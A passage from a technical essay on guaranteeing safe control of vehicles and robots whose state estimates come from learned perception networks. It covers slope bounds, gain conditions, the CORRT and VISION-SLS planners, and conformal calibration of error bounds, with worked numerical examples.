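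Tests at every multiple of 10 cm could not detect the oscillating error M sin²(10πx), but a slope bound limits it too. If S is 0.2 and the training positions are 10 cm apart, M can't exceed about 9 mm, provided the value of S is right.

### Estimating the slope by dense sampling

Dean and colleagues estimate S from a second set of images, taken at many states around each training state. For each new state, they divide the change in error by the distance from the training state a, then take the largest result as Ŝ. They add a margin because Ŝ cannot exceed S but may fall below it if the steepest slope lies between two samples.

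The margin requires more assumptions. Let x* be the state with the steepest slope, and suppose that it is at least a distance τ from a. Suppose also that every state in the neighbourhood has a sample within ε of it, and that the error changes by at most L per metre between any two states there. If x′ is a sample within ε of x*, then

|e(x*) − e(a)| ≤ |e(x′) − e(a)| + |e(x*) − e(x′)| ≤ Ŝ (|x* − a| + ε) + Lε

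Dividing by |x* − a|, which is at least τ, gives

S ≤ Ŝ (1 + ε/τ) + Lε/τ

For example, with Ŝ = 0.15, L = 0.5, ε = 5 cm and τ = 50 cm, S is at most 0.215.

The weak point of this estimate is that it requires L. L limits the slope between every pair of nearby states, whereas S compares each state only with the training state, so S can't be larger than L. Knowing L therefore already gives a valid bound on S, and sampling only tightens it from 0.5 to 0.215. Without L, an engineer can't compute the margin. Dean's doctoral thesis, *Reliable Machine Learning in Feedback Systems* (2021), leaves out the estimate and treats S as an assumption about the problem, because the conditions that would validate an estimate are no more natural than assuming S directly. That seems right, although samples can still refute a value of S, as when a single observed slope of 0.3 rules out S = 0.2.

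The number of samples needed also grows exponentially with the number of state components, d. Covering the neighbourhood of one training state takes (r/ε)ᵈ samples. The table gives this sample count for r = 2 m and ε = 5 cm, with angles scaled so that they count like distances.

| Components | Example | Samples per training state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sideways position in a lane | 40 |
| 2 | Position on the ground | 1,600 |
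| 3 | Position on the ground and heading | 64,000 |
| 6 | Position and orientation of a drone | 4.1 billion |

The number of pixels does not appear in the formula, so a higher-resolution camera requires no more samples than a lower-resolution one. This is an advantage of learning the inverse map, whose output has only a few components. But a grid of this kind is already impractical for six components, and the engineer would need one around every training state.

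### How error and distance increase each other

The trusted region is useful only if the car stays inside it. The car can't check this from its own position estimate, because that estimate comes from the network. The engineer has to prove in advance, from the way the car moves, that it will stay inside.

Dean and colleagues assume a known linear motion model and a controller that computes each command as a linear function of past readings. A Kalman filter followed by a linear steering rule is one such controller. The effect of perception errors on the state is then a weighted sum of the past errors,

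g₁eₖ₋₁ + g₂eₖ₋₂ + g₃eₖ₋₃ + …

and the motion model and the controller together determine the weights. The gain G is the largest deviation that errors of size at most 1 can cause, whatever their order and signs. For a single state component it equals |g₁| + |g₂| + |g₃| + …. Since G covers every possible sequence, the errors need not be random, independent or zero on average. It therefore covers the constant bias that makes a Kalman filter overconfident.

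Suppose the lane car's controller sets the sideways speed to −5 times the network's output. With a cycle of 0.1 seconds, the next position is x − 0.5(x + e) = 0.5x − 0.5e. The weights on the current and past errors have sizes 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, and add up to G = 1. If every reading is 10 cm too far left, the car settles 10 cm to the right of the lane centre, where the reading is zero. No stabilising linear controller can bring G below 1 for this car, because the car can come to rest only where the reading is zero. For a vehicle with inertia, which can overshoot, G may be larger. *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which such limits also affect how well controllers with learned perception perform and how much data they need.

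Four more quantities complete the argument. D is the planned deviation, the largest distance from the training states that the car would reach with perfect perception. R₀ is the largest error at any training state. E is the largest perception error during the drive, and δ is the largest distance that the car actually reaches from the training states. Perception errors push the car away from the data:

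δ ≤ D + G E

Distance from the data raises the possible error, as long as δ is no larger than r:

E ≤ R₀ + S δ

Substituting the limit on δ into the limit on E gives E ≤ R₀ + SD + SGE. If SG is less than 1, this rearranges to

E ≤ (S D + R₀) / (1 − S G)

The opposite substitution gives the distance:

δ ≤ (D + G R₀) / (1 − S G)

The slope bound holds only within the radius r, so the limit on δ must not exceed r. Solving for G turns this requirement into a condition on the controller:

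G ≤ (1 − D/r) / (S + R₀/r)

Although each inequality relies on the other, the reasoning is not circular, because the state at step k depends only on perception errors from earlier steps. If those errors were all within the limit on E, the car is within the limit on δ at step k. The error at step k is then within its limit too, and the same reasoning applies to the next step.

The 2019 paper, Dean and colleagues' conference poster and Dean's thesis all give the numerator of the error bound as D + R₀, but the inequalities in their proof lead to SD + R₀. The printed bound is still valid but larger than necessary when S is below 1, and it is too small when S is above 1. With S = 2, G = 0.25, D = 0.3 m and R₀ = 0.1 m, the error can reach 1.4 m if both inequalities hold with equality, but the printed formula gives 0.8 m. The missing factor does not affect the condition on G.

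### A worked example

Take a vehicle with S = 0.2, G = 2, R₀ = 0.1 m, D = 0.3 m and r = 2 m. The product SG is 0.4, so

E ≤ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.1) / 0.6 = 0.27 m

δ ≤ (0.3 + 2 × 0.1) / 0.6 = 0.83 m

The vehicle stays well within the 2 m radius, and the guarantee holds. On the planned path, 0.3 m from the data, the error can reach 0.16 m. This can push the vehicle out to 0.62 m, where the error can reach 0.22 m and push it out to 0.75 m. Each increase in distance is 0.4 times the previous one, so the distance approaches 0.83 m without exceeding it.

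At S = 0.5 the product SG is 1, and each increase is as large as the one before. The possible distance grows from 0.3 m to 0.8, 1.3, 1.8 and 2.3 m, and the last of these is outside the 2 m radius where the slope bound holds. The guarantee already fails once S exceeds 0.375, because the limit on the distance then exceeds 2 m.

| S | Limit on the error | Limit on the distance | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
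| 0 | 0.10 m | 0.50 m | Holds |
| 0.1 | 0.16 m | 0.63 m | Holds |
| 0.2 | 0.27 m | 0.83 m | Holds |
| 0.3 | 0.48 m | 1.25 m | Holds |
| 0.375 | 0.85 m | 2.00 m | Just holds |
| 0.5 | None | None | Fails |

Near the threshold, the error limits are very sensitive to S. An engineer who assumed S = 0.3 when the true value was 0.375 would calculate an error limit of 0.48 m instead of 0.85 m.

The limit on the perception error also limits how far perception errors can shift a state estimate. The lane filter has a gain of 0.2, so it weights the latest perception error by 0.2, the one before it by 0.16, the one before that by 0.128, and so on. These weights add up to 1, so perception errors of at most 0.27 m shift the estimate by at most 0.27 m, on top of any error from the motion model.

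### Designing the controller

The engineer can't choose S after training the network, but can choose a controller with a smaller G. A controller that reacts weakly to its readings passes on less of their error, but it usually also follows the planned path less closely, which increases D.

Dean and colleagues work this out for a vehicle that follows a series of waypoints. The planned deviation is then at most ρ + ΔW, where ρ is the largest distance from a waypoint to the nearest training state, Δ is the largest step between successive waypoints, and W measures how far the vehicle falls behind per metre of step. The condition on the controller becomes

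(S + R₀/r) G + (Δ/r) W + ρ/r ≤ 1

The motion model links G and W, so the designer can't make both arbitrarily small. A better network or more training data allows larger steps and waypoints that are further from the data.

To find a controller that meets this condition, they use system level synthesis, which optimises the weights g₁, g₂ and so on directly and then constructs a controller that produces them. For a fixed error limit γ, the problem is convex, so standard software can find the best solution. The designer repeats the calculation for different values of γ. *VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to nonlinear systems.

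In the standard design, the engineer can tune the Kalman filter and the steering rule separately. Under worst-case errors, tuning them separately no longer gives the best controller, and Dean and colleagues point out that the optimal controller contains no clear estimate of the state. The error limit also depends on both the network and the controller, because the same network can make larger errors if another controller lets the car move further from the training data.

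### Whether the condition is too strict

Worst-case methods are often stricter than a real system needs, so Dean and colleagues ask whether a weaker condition would do. They consider a vehicle that should return to a target state and stay there, with a network that makes no error at the target. D and R₀ are then zero, and the condition reduces to SG < 1.

They show that it can't be relaxed for systems on which a constant error has the greatest effect of all errors of a given size. For any such system, they construct an error function with slope 1/G under which the vehicle no longer reliably returns to its target. In one of their examples, the controller sets an object's acceleration using a Kalman filter and a standard feedback rule.

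The lane car belongs to this class. Its G is 1, so the critical slope is also 1. The error function e(x) = −x is harmful because it makes the network output x + e(x) = 0 wherever the car is. The car then receives no information about its position, so no controller could bring it back to the centre.

However, the condition is necessary only when the engineer knows nothing about the error except its slope bound. The error function e(x) = x has a slope of the same size as e(x) = −x, but it makes the network output 2x. With a controller that sets the sideways speed to −2 times the output, the next position would be x − 0.1 × 2 × 2x = 0.6x, and the car would return to the centre faster than with a correct reading. A particular network may therefore work well when SG exceeds 1, but an engineer can't show this from the slope bound alone.

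### The driving-simulator experiment

Dean and colleagues tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator that renders realistic road scenes. The vehicle had to follow a circular course using 800 by 600 pixel images from a dashboard camera. They replaced the dynamics of a real car with a linear model that treats motion in the two ground directions separately.

The experiments used two perception systems. One was a small neural network with a single convolutional layer, trained on about 30,000 images from positions close to the course. The other was visual odometry, which matched each new image to one of about 200 reference images with known poses and calculated the camera's pose from the matched features. For both systems, plots of the error against the distance to the nearest training state were consistent with a slope bound.

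They then compared two standard controllers with versions of them that also met the condition on G. One standard controller used a Kalman filter and would be optimal if perception errors were independent normal noise. The other minimised the worst-case deviation for errors up to a fixed size. Over 200 runs, the controllers that met the condition kept the vehicle within a bounded distance of the training data. Both standard controllers drove it away from the data, where perception failed and the vehicle lost the course.

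The second standard controller was designed for worst-case errors, but it failed because its design assumed a fixed limit on the error, and the real limit grew as the vehicle moved away from the training data. In the 100 runs reported in the poster, failures were less frequent with visual odometry than with the neural network, which the poster relates to the different slopes of their errors.

The experiment supports the explanation of how perception and control fail together, but is a weaker test of the guarantee. Dean and colleagues report the median and quartiles of the tracking error, whereas the theorem concerns the worst run. Visual odometry may also violate the slope bound when feature matching fails, because the calculated position can then jump. Dean and colleagues saw no unsafe behaviour from such jumps with the robust controllers and suggest that no jumps occurred. The simulator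 also computed every image from the vehicle's position and heading alone, so the error was a fixed function of the state, as the theorem requires.

### Why a small average error is not enough

Engineers usually test a network by its average error, which is much easier to measure than a slope bound. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (Dean and Recht, 2020) shows that even zero average error is not enough to keep a system stable.

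Simple numbers illustrate their example. Suppose that a system's distance from its target doubles at every step, and the controller then subtracts 1.5 times the network's output. The network outputs the correct distance everywhere below 1 m except at 0.5 m, where it outputs zero. It also outputs zero at 1 m and beyond, which is outside its training data. If the system reaches 0.5 m, a correct output would bring it to 2 × 0.5 − 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 m. With an output of zero, it moves to 1 m instead. The output there is zero again, so the distance grows to 2 m, 4 m and 8 m.

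If the network fails at only a single point in the training region, its average error there is zero, because a point has no width. A real network would fail over a narrow range instead, but its average error could still be tiny. A disturbance or a change of waypoint can move the system into that range, and one wrong correction may then take it permanently outside the training data.

Dean and colleagues describe two further difficulties with ordinary statistical guarantees. A new controller visits different states from the one that collected the data, so the distribution of images changes. The guarantee also depends on the largest error, which common resampling methods do not estimate reliably. Methods that calibrate error sets on recorded data allow a small failure rate instead of bounding the largest error.

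Dean and Recht therefore look for a limit on the error that holds at every state in a region. They assume that during training, a simple but noisy position sensor labels the images and the controller drives the system to evenly spread positions. Their perception method estimates the position for a new image as a weighted average of the position labels of all training images whose pixel values are within a distance h of the new image's. The method assumes that images are similar if and only if they come from nearby positions.

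With T training images and a position that has p components, the largest perception error is at most about

c₁h + c₂ T^(−1/4) h^(−p/4)

where c₁ and c₂ are constants, apart from a slowly growing logarithmic factor. The first term grows with h because the average then includes images from positions further away. The second shrinks with h because averaging more labels removes more of their noise. The two terms balance when h is proportional to T^(−1/(p+4)), and the limit on the error then falls at the same rate.

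Dean and Recht use these estimates in a controller that treats them as exact. They define the controller's cost as the larger of its worst deviation from the waypoints and its largest command, each multiplied by a chosen weight, and compare this cost with that of the same controller under perfect perception. The excess cost is at most proportional to the largest perception error, so its upper bound also falls as T^(−1/(p+4)).

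For a position on the ground, p is 2 and the exponent is −1/6. Halving the guaranteed upper limit therefore takes 2⁶ = 64 times as many images, and reducing it to a tenth takes a million times as many. With six components, halving the limit takes 1,024 times as many. The actual cost may fall faster than the limit.

Their simulations show that control can fail where the training data are not dense enough. In one, a drone with a downward-facing camera was trained on 2,000 images from circles of about 35 to 45 m in radius, and it successfully followed an oval course with half-widths of 38 and 40 m. When they narrowed the smaller half-width to 32 m, part of the course lay outside the training data. The errors grew there until the drone left the training region and became unstable. It briefly obtained correct positions again but did not recover.

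A simulated car failed on a course through well-sampled positions because the training images covered too few headings at those positions. An image depends on both position and heading, and the car was close to the training data only in position. Another system, which kept adding new images to its map as it drove, completed the course.

### New positions and new conditions

The same problem arises with everything else that affects the image. If the state contains only position and heading, the guarantee covers new positions and headings in the same scene under the same conditions. In fog or at night, a car at a training position is still at zero distance from the data, so the formula still gives the error limit for clear daylight.

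Dean and colleagues note that many of their results extend to random effects on the image if these shift the network's output by a limited amount. Pixel noise and small obstructions may qualify. If such effects shift the output by at most β in every state, the engineer can replace R₀ with R₀ + β. In the worked example, β = 0.1 m raises the limit on the error from 0.27 to 0.43 m and the limit on the distance from 0.83 to 1.17 m. But the engineer needs to know β beforehand. Some spacecraft networks trained only on renderings were occasionally wrong by more than 30° on photographs, so a valid β for them would be too large to be useful.

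An engineer could also make the conditions part of the state, for example by adding fog density as a component, collecting images at many densities, and assuming a slope bound that covers density as well as position. On the grid used earlier, with fog density scaled to count like distance, this would multiply the number of samples by 40. A controller can steer a car back towards the training positions, but it can't make the fog thinner, so any fog denser than in the training images adds directly to the planned deviation D, however good the controller is.

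Some errors do not fit the scheme even in a fixed scene. Jarin-Lipschitz (2020), in *Evaluating Robust, Perception Based Control with Quadrotors*, examines the approach for drones that navigate by visual-inertial odometry. The odometry's drift depends on the route flown so far, so two flights can reach the same state with different errors, and a function of the present state alone can't describe them. New objects are even harder to include. An engineer can measure the density of fog, but no short list of numbers covers every vehicle, animal or fallen branch that might appear on the road.

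## Keeping a nonlinear system inside the trusted region

Dean and colleagues' guarantee requires a linear motion model. A steered car's motion is nonlinear, because its sideways speed is its forward speed multiplied by the sine of its heading. Chou and colleagues prove a guarantee for nonlinear systems like this. They bound the network's error near its training data, calculate how far that error can push the state estimate and the vehicle, and plan only paths on which the vehicle stays where the bound holds.

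### How the observer recovers the speed

With position coordinates p₁ and p₂, heading φ and speed v, the motion model of their simulated car is

p₁′ = v cos φ,  p₂′ = v sin φ,  φ′ = ω,  v′ = a

where a prime denotes a rate of change, and the commands are the turning rate ω and the acceleration a. The network outputs only the position and heading, so the observer has to work out the speed. It updates its estimate of all four numbers by

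x̂′ = f(x̂) + B u + K (y − C x̂)

The terms f(x̂) + B u are the motion model evaluated at the estimate. The last term corrects the estimate in proportion to the innovation, as in a Kalman filter, except that K is a fixed matrix.

One row of K adjusts the speed estimate. Suppose the car is driving at 4 m/s and the observer estimates 3 m/s. The network's positions are then consistently ahead of the predicted ones, and this row raises the speed estimate until the gap closes. Perception errors can affect the speed estimate in the same way. If the network's position error grows by half a metre every second, the speed estimate drifts towards a value 0.5 m/s too high, even though the network never outputs a speed.

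### Contraction

An observer is contracting if any two estimates that start apart and receive the same readings approach each other exponentially. With perfect readings and a perfect motion model, the true state also satisfies the observer's equation, because the correction term is zero at the true state. Every estimate therefore converges to the true state. Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine (2021) explain in *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* that this property suits learned components because an engineer can treat the learning error as an outside disturbance, and the long-run estimation error is then at most proportional to it.

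The distance between two estimates usually needs a special definition. An estimate with the right position but the wrong speed soon has the wrong position too, so its position error grows before it shrinks. Engineers therefore look for a contraction metric, a way of weighting the state components so that the total distance shrinks from the start. Convex optimisation can find one for systems with polynomial equations and up to about twelve state components. To use this method, Chou and colleagues replaced the sine and cosine in the car model with polynomials.

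An observer can fail to be contracting even when its network is accurate. *Geometry–Induced Contraction Degradation and Stabilization of Learning-Enabled Observers* (Acharya and Fleck, 2026) studies observers with a learned forward map h, which correct the estimate by K(y − h(x̂)). Whether this correction helps depends on the slope of h as well as its values. The map h(x) = x + 0.01 sin(200x) is within 1 cm of the correct reading everywhere, but its slope varies between −1 and 3. Where the slope is −1, an estimate slightly too far left produces a predicted reading too far right, and the correction moves the estimate further left. With a gain of 0.2, a tiny error there grows by 20% per cycle, whereas it would shrink by 20% at the correct slope of 1.

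In this example the growth stops within 2 cm, because the ripples average out over longer distances. The problem can be harder to fix when the state has several components. In experiments with real images, Acharya and Fleck found accurate measurements for which no rescaling of the correction made the observer contracting. The inverse map used by Chou and colleagues avoids this difficulty because their contraction calculation uses the constant matrix C instead of the network's slope, and the network's error enters only as a disturbance. Bounding the size of that error is therefore enough.

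### Two coupled errors

Let d₁ be the weighted distance between the planned state and the true state, and d₂ the weighted distance between the true state and the estimate. Up to a change of letters, Chou and colleagues derive

d₁′ ≤ −λ₁ d₁ + κ d₂ + w₁

d₂′ ≤ −λ₂ d₂ + μ (E + N) + w₂

In the first inequality, λ₁ is the rate at which the controller pulls the vehicle back to its plan. The controller acts on the estimate instead of the true state, and κ is a bound on the harm this does per unit of estimation error. The term w₁ covers disturbances to the motion, such as wheel slip. In the second inequality, λ₂ is the observer's contraction rate and μ measures how strongly the observer reacts to the network's output. E bounds the perception error, N is the most that pixel noise can change the network's output, and w₂ is the effect of motion disturbances on the estimate.

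For their car, λ₁ was 2.5 per second and κ was 3.28. A lasting estimation error of one unit therefore adds at most 3.28/2.5 ≈ 1.3 units to the tracking error.

If E is a constant, the second inequality contains only d₂ and can be solved by itself. Writing w for the sum of its disturbance terms,

d₂(t) ≤ w/λ₂ + (d₂(0) − w/λ₂) e^(−λ₂t)

For example, suppose that, with distances in metres, λ₂ = 1 per second, μ = 1 per second, E = 0.08, N = 0 and w₂ = 0.02. Then w = 0.10, and an initial estimation error of 0.30 m falls to at most 0.11 m after three seconds, with the bound approaching 0.10 m over time. If λ₁ = 2, κ = 3 and w₁ = 0.04, the bound on the tracking error approaches (3 × 0.10 + 0.04)/2 = 0.17 m.

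If the perception error grows with distance from the plan, each inequality depends on the other. Suppose E = 0.08 + 0.2 d₁. In the long run,

d₁ ≤ 1.5 d₂ + 0.02 and d₂ ≤ 0.10 + 0.2 d₁

Substituting the limit on d₁ leaves one inequality,

d₂ ≤ 0.104 + 0.3 d₂

so d₂ is at most 0.15 m and d₁ at most 0.24 m. A limit exists because 0.3 is less than 1. For a general slope bound S, the condition is Sκμ/(λ₁λ₂) < 1. This is the linear theorem's condition SG < 1, with κμ/(λ₁λ₂) in place of the gain G. In the example, S must be below 0.67.

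The constants are valid only in a limited region, so the errors must also stay small enough for the vehicle and its estimate to remain there. Acharya and Fleck give a simple test for an observer that makes one correction per cycle. Suppose that within a radius r the error shrinks by at least a fraction m per cycle, and disturbances add at most w per cycle. An error that starts within r stays there if w ≤ m r, and it settles to at most w/m. With m = 0.2 and r = 50 cm, the observer can tolerate disturbances of up to 10 cm per cycle.

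### Three bounds on the perception error

Chou and colleagues offer three choices for E. A constant bound is the largest error anywhere in the trusted region. It is simple, but a large error in one place raises the bound everywhere. A distance bound starts from the error at a training state near the plan, then adds S times the distance from that state to the furthest place the vehicle might be. Large errors elsewhere don't affect it, but it grows with how far the vehicle might stray from the plan, even if the true error is nearly constant. A local bound takes the largest training error among the states the vehicle might reach and adds S times the size of the largest gap in the training data.

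The table compares them for S = 0.2, a maximum error of 30 cm over the whole region, and gaps of 25 cm. The nearest training state is 5 cm from the plan and has an error of 3 cm. The largest training error within reach is 4 cm if the vehicle can deviate by 0.1 m, and 6 cm if it can deviate by 1 m.

| Bound | Deviation up to 0.1 m | Deviation up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 30 cm | 30 cm |
| Distance | 0.2 × (10 + 5) + 3 = 6 cm | 0.2 × (100 + 5) + 3 = 24 cm |
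| Local | 0.2 × 25 + 4 = 9 cm | 0.2 × 25 + 6 = 11 cm |

The local bound, as printed, can be too small at the edge of the reachable states. Chou and colleagues measure a gap by the radius of the largest ball that fits inside the region without touching a training state. If training positions are 1 m apart along a line, this radius is 0.5 m. But if the reachable positions start 0.01 m past one training position and end at the next, the near edge is 0.99 m from the only training position among them. The error at that edge can exceed the training error by 0.99 S, but the formula allows only 0.5 S.

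The repair is to define the gap as the largest distance from any state to its nearest training state, and to include training states up to that distance outside the reachable set. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020), which presents a related method for learned motion models, already defines the gap by the distance to the nearest training state.

### Estimating the constants from samples

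Chou and colleagues estimate S and κ with extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, because neither can be read directly from a trained network. In the procedure Knuth and colleagues describe, an engineer estimates S by drawing a batch of random pairs of states, dividing the change in error between each pair by the distance between them, and keeping only the largest slope. Repeating this for many batches gives a collection of maxima.

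As batches grow, the distribution of such maxima can converge to only one of three families, if it converges at all. Only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper end, which is the steepest possible slope. The engineer fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima, checks the fit with a standard test, and adds a margin to the fitted upper end for the fit's uncertainty. If the fitted upper end is 0.20 with a standard error of 0.01, the 95% confidence estimate is 0.20 + 1.645 × 0.01 ≈ 0.216.

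This improves on taking the largest slope observed, because it extrapolates beyond the sample. However, Chou et al. and Knuth et al. both acknowledge that the stated confidence holds only in the limit of infinitely many samples. Passing the test shows only that the maxima are compatible with a reverse Weibull distribution. The confidence that all the constants are correct also falls as their number grows. The car needed four, so if each estimate were independently correct with 95% probability, all four would be correct with about 81% probability.

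The main danger is that sampling will miss a narrow region where the error changes steeply. Suppose the perception error jumps by 10 cm over a single millimetre of a 10 m road. A random pair of points shows the full slope of 100 only if both fall within that millimetre, which happens about once in 100 million pairs. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, found this weakness in CLEVER, a method for testing image classifiers, and concluded that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), CLEVER also estimates the upper end of a reverse Weibull distribution, from slopes sampled around an image. Goodfellow showed that rounding a network's input in tiny steps, joined by narrow ramps, hides almost all of the network's slope from such sampling.

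Samples alone give only a lower limit on the steepest slope, as Keslin notes in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026). Extreme value theory addresses this by assuming that unsampled slopes continue the pattern of the sampled ones. This assumption is plausible for a smooth network in a fixed scene, but less so where an object can suddenly block the view.

The procedure also requires the error to be a fixed function of the variables that describe the scene. If two images from the same state have different errors, the distance between their states is zero and the slope is infinite. Chou and colleagues therefore assume noiseless training images. Changing light has the same effect as noise. Their method accepts extra variables, such as obstacle positions, but the robot has to know the values of those variables.

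### Rejecting paths that leave the region

Chou and colleagues build these limits into a planner called CORRT. It grows a tree of possible paths from the starting state, as many motion planners do. At each step it picks a point on the tree, a random command and a random duration, and uses the motion model to compute where the vehicle would go. It then integrates the two inequalities along this new piece. The resulting limit on d₁ defines a tube around the plan that contains every state the vehicle might reach, and the limit on d₂ defines a similar tube for the estimate.

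The planner adds the new piece only if the tube of true states avoids all obstacles and stays inside both the region that the perception network's training data cover and the region where the controller works. The estimates must also stay where the controller and observer work, and both distances must stay within the range for which the engineer estimated κ. The search ends when the whole tube, not just the planned path, lies inside the goal.

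For example, the training images for a simulated quadrotor covered heights from 0.5 to 4.5 m. If the tube extends 0.3 m above and below the plan, the planned height must stay between 0.8 and 4.2 m. The planner makes these checks before the vehicle moves, so it needs no warning signal from the network during flight.

### The car, the quadrotor and the arm

All three tests were simulated. The car drove among five obstacles using a 48 by 48 pixel camera that also measured depth, and its network was trained on 250,000 images with varying obstacle positions. The quadrotor moved in a vertical plane and used colour images from one fixed scene. Chou and colleagues planned 150 journeys for each and compared CORRT with a planner that ignored the trusted region and another that assumed perfect knowledge of the state. The table gives the final error divided by the initial error, averaged over the journeys.

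| Error | CORRT | Trusted region ignored | Estimation error ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, tracking | 0.175 | 17.49 | 1.52 |
| Car, estimation | 0.032 | 143.4 | 3.60 |
| Quadrotor, tracking | 0.151 | 39.30 | 40.56 |
| Quadrotor, estimation | 0.029 | 52.64 | 63.53 |

A few disastrous runs dominate the large averages. The car's ratio of 17.49, for instance, has a standard deviation of about 80. The number of journeys that left their tracking tubes is more informative, and with CORRT it was zero. When the planner ignored the trusted region, the car left its tube in 90 of 150 journeys and the quadrotor in 61. When it ignored estimation error, the car left in 60 and the quadrotor in 142. In one crash, the planned path took the car outside the training positions, and the network's error rose. The estimate then diverged, and the car followed it.

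The third system was a seven-joint robot arm holding a rubber duck, whose three orientation angles had to be determined from camera images to within 0.1 radians. CORRT achieved this in all 100 trials by moving the arm to places where the perception error was smaller. A stationary arm succeeded in only 7 trials. Moving the arm without regard to the trusted region succeeded in 79, and in one of the failures the arm moved so close to the camera that the duck left the image.

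These results are strong evidence that a planner should treat the edge of the training data like an obstacle. The size of the remaining risk is less certain, because 150 journeys without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 2%. The test images also came from the same renderer as the training images, so only unfamiliar states could produce unfamiliar inputs.

### VISION-SLS

In VISION-SLS, Leeman and colleagues use larger images and also test a real robot. They pass each image through the pretrained network DINOv2, the predecessor of the general-purpose DINOv3 network used for spacecraft. A small network then reduces DINOv2's output to a few numbers, which should equal a linear function Cx of the state. The small network and the matrix C are trained together. The training objective rewards agreement between the network's output and Cx, and favors a C from which the full state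 can be worked out over several steps. For a simulated car, the three resulting numbers are mixtures of position and heading, with no weight on speed.

The error bound is a polynomial b(x) in some of the state components, such as the car's position. Leeman and colleagues fit it to lie just above the errors on a calibration set, with a penalty for each error that exceeds it. The bound can therefore be small in one part of a car park and large in another. The method optimises the path and the controller together, so that the vehicle avoids places where the images are uninformative. In one test, a nearly opaque patch hid part of the car park from an overhead camera, and the planned path went around it.

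To measure coverage, they drew 500 random states and counted how often the error was below the bound. Coverage was 91.4% with 50 calibration points, 97.4% with 250, and 99% with 500 or 1,500. The safety proof assumes that the bound holds at every step. If it had an independent 99% chance of holding for each of 30 images in a drive, it would hold for all 30 only 74% of the time. Exceeding the bound once needn't cause a collision, but the proof would no longer apply to that drive. The proof also includes the error from approximating the motion as linear around the plan, but the code omits it.

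Across 750 simulated drives, the car reached its goal without a collision in 98.5% and violated a constraint in 1.6%. A controller that assumed perfect observations succeeded in 93.5% of drives, and one that sought informative views without safety margins succeeded in 48.1%. A simulated quadrotor with an onboard camera violated no constraints, but it also violated none under the controller that assumed perfect observations, so that test doesn't show that the margins were necessary.

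The real robot, a small wheeled TurtleBot 4, drove past furniture in an office. Its small network was trained on 1,096 images, and the error bound was a constant 0.05, which covered 99.8% of the errors along the route. The robot stayed inside its tubes and avoided the furniture in all three runs. The method can therefore run on real hardware, but three successes are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%.

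Leeman and colleagues collected the 1,096 images under varying lighting. This probably made the network less sensitive to lighting, but it also made those conditions part of the training distribution. They report no runs under lighting that was missing from the training images, so the 99.8% coverage doesn't measure performance on out-of-distribution inputs. A direct test would hold out all images taken in one kind of light, such as low sun through a window, fit the network and the bound to the rest, and measure coverage on the held-out images.

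Leeman and colleagues describe the bound as most reliable near its calibration data. They expect the DINOv2 features to carry over to new surroundings better than the bound does, and they propose refitting only b(x) there, which takes few images. Someone still has to collect those images, with known states, before the robot can rely on the new bound.

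## Error sets calibrated on recorded data

Conformal prediction assumes that future cases resemble recorded ones, whereas a slope bound relies on an assumption about how the error changes between training states. An engineer measures the network's errors on labelled images not used in training, then computes a bound that has a chosen probability, such as 90%, of containing the next error. The network can have any structure and its errors any distribution. However, in the other 10% of cases the error can exceed the bound by any amount.

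### Split conformal prediction

The method is called "split" because the engineer divides the labelled data into a training set and a calibration set. If the calibration set for the lane network contains 99 images, the bound for 90% coverage is the 90th smallest of the 99 error sizes. If that error is 12 cm and the network outputs 0.60 m for a new image, the error set runs from 0.48 to 0.72 m.

If the new error and the 99 calibration errors all arise in the same way, the new one is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100 among them, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. Leaving ties aside, this is the same as its chance of being within the bound, which is the 90th smallest calibration error. An error above the bound would have at least 90 errors below it and so a rank of at least 91, while an error within it would have a rank of at most 90.

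Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, give the general rule. With K calibration errors and a permitted failure rate δ, the bound is the error with rank

⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The formula has K + 1 instead of K because the new error also takes a rank. If the result is larger than K, no recorded error is large enough and the bound is infinite. A 90% target therefore requires at least 9 calibration errors, and a 99% target at least 99.

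The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets. Another 99 images would give a slightly different bound, and if the images are independent, the true coverage of such bounds varies with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. With 999 images, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point. The 90% is also an average over everything the images show. If a fifth of them show bends, the bound could hold for every image of a straight but only half the images of bends.

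The quantity that the engineer sorts is called the nonconformity score. It can be, for example, the error itself, the largest error in a whole drive, or the error divided by an uncertainty score.

### Frames and whole drives

The argument about ranks requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 errors is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but errors on successive frames from one drive generally aren't. Neighbouring frames share light and a stretch of road, and 99 frames at ten per second cover less than ten seconds. If the sun sets later in the drive, the errors after sunset are not exchangeable with the earlier ones.

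Shuffling the frames before dividing them into calibration and test sets gives most test frames a near-duplicate in the calibration set. The measured coverage is then close to 90%, even though the bound may fail throughout the next drive.

Whole drives can be exchangeable even when the frames within them are not. An engineer can record 99 drives, take the largest error in each, and use the 90th smallest of these maxima as the bound. For a new drive of the same kind, there is a 90% chance that every frame stays within the bound, however dependent the errors within a drive are. The worst-case results for controllers require this type of bound because they assume that the error limit E holds at every step. If E holds throughout 90% of drives, the limits on the vehicle's deviation also hold in at least 90% of drives.

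An engineer could instead calibrate each time step separately and add up the failure probabilities, but this needs far more data. To cover all 90 steps of a drive with 95% probability, each step would need a coverage of 99.94%, which takes at least 1,799 recorded drives. Calibrating on the largest error in each drive takes at least 19.

The recorded drives must also come from the controller that the engineer intends to use, because drives with different controllers are not exchangeable. If the engineer uses the bound to improve the controller, the guarantee no longer holds until the engineer records drives with the new controller.

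### Different bounds for different states

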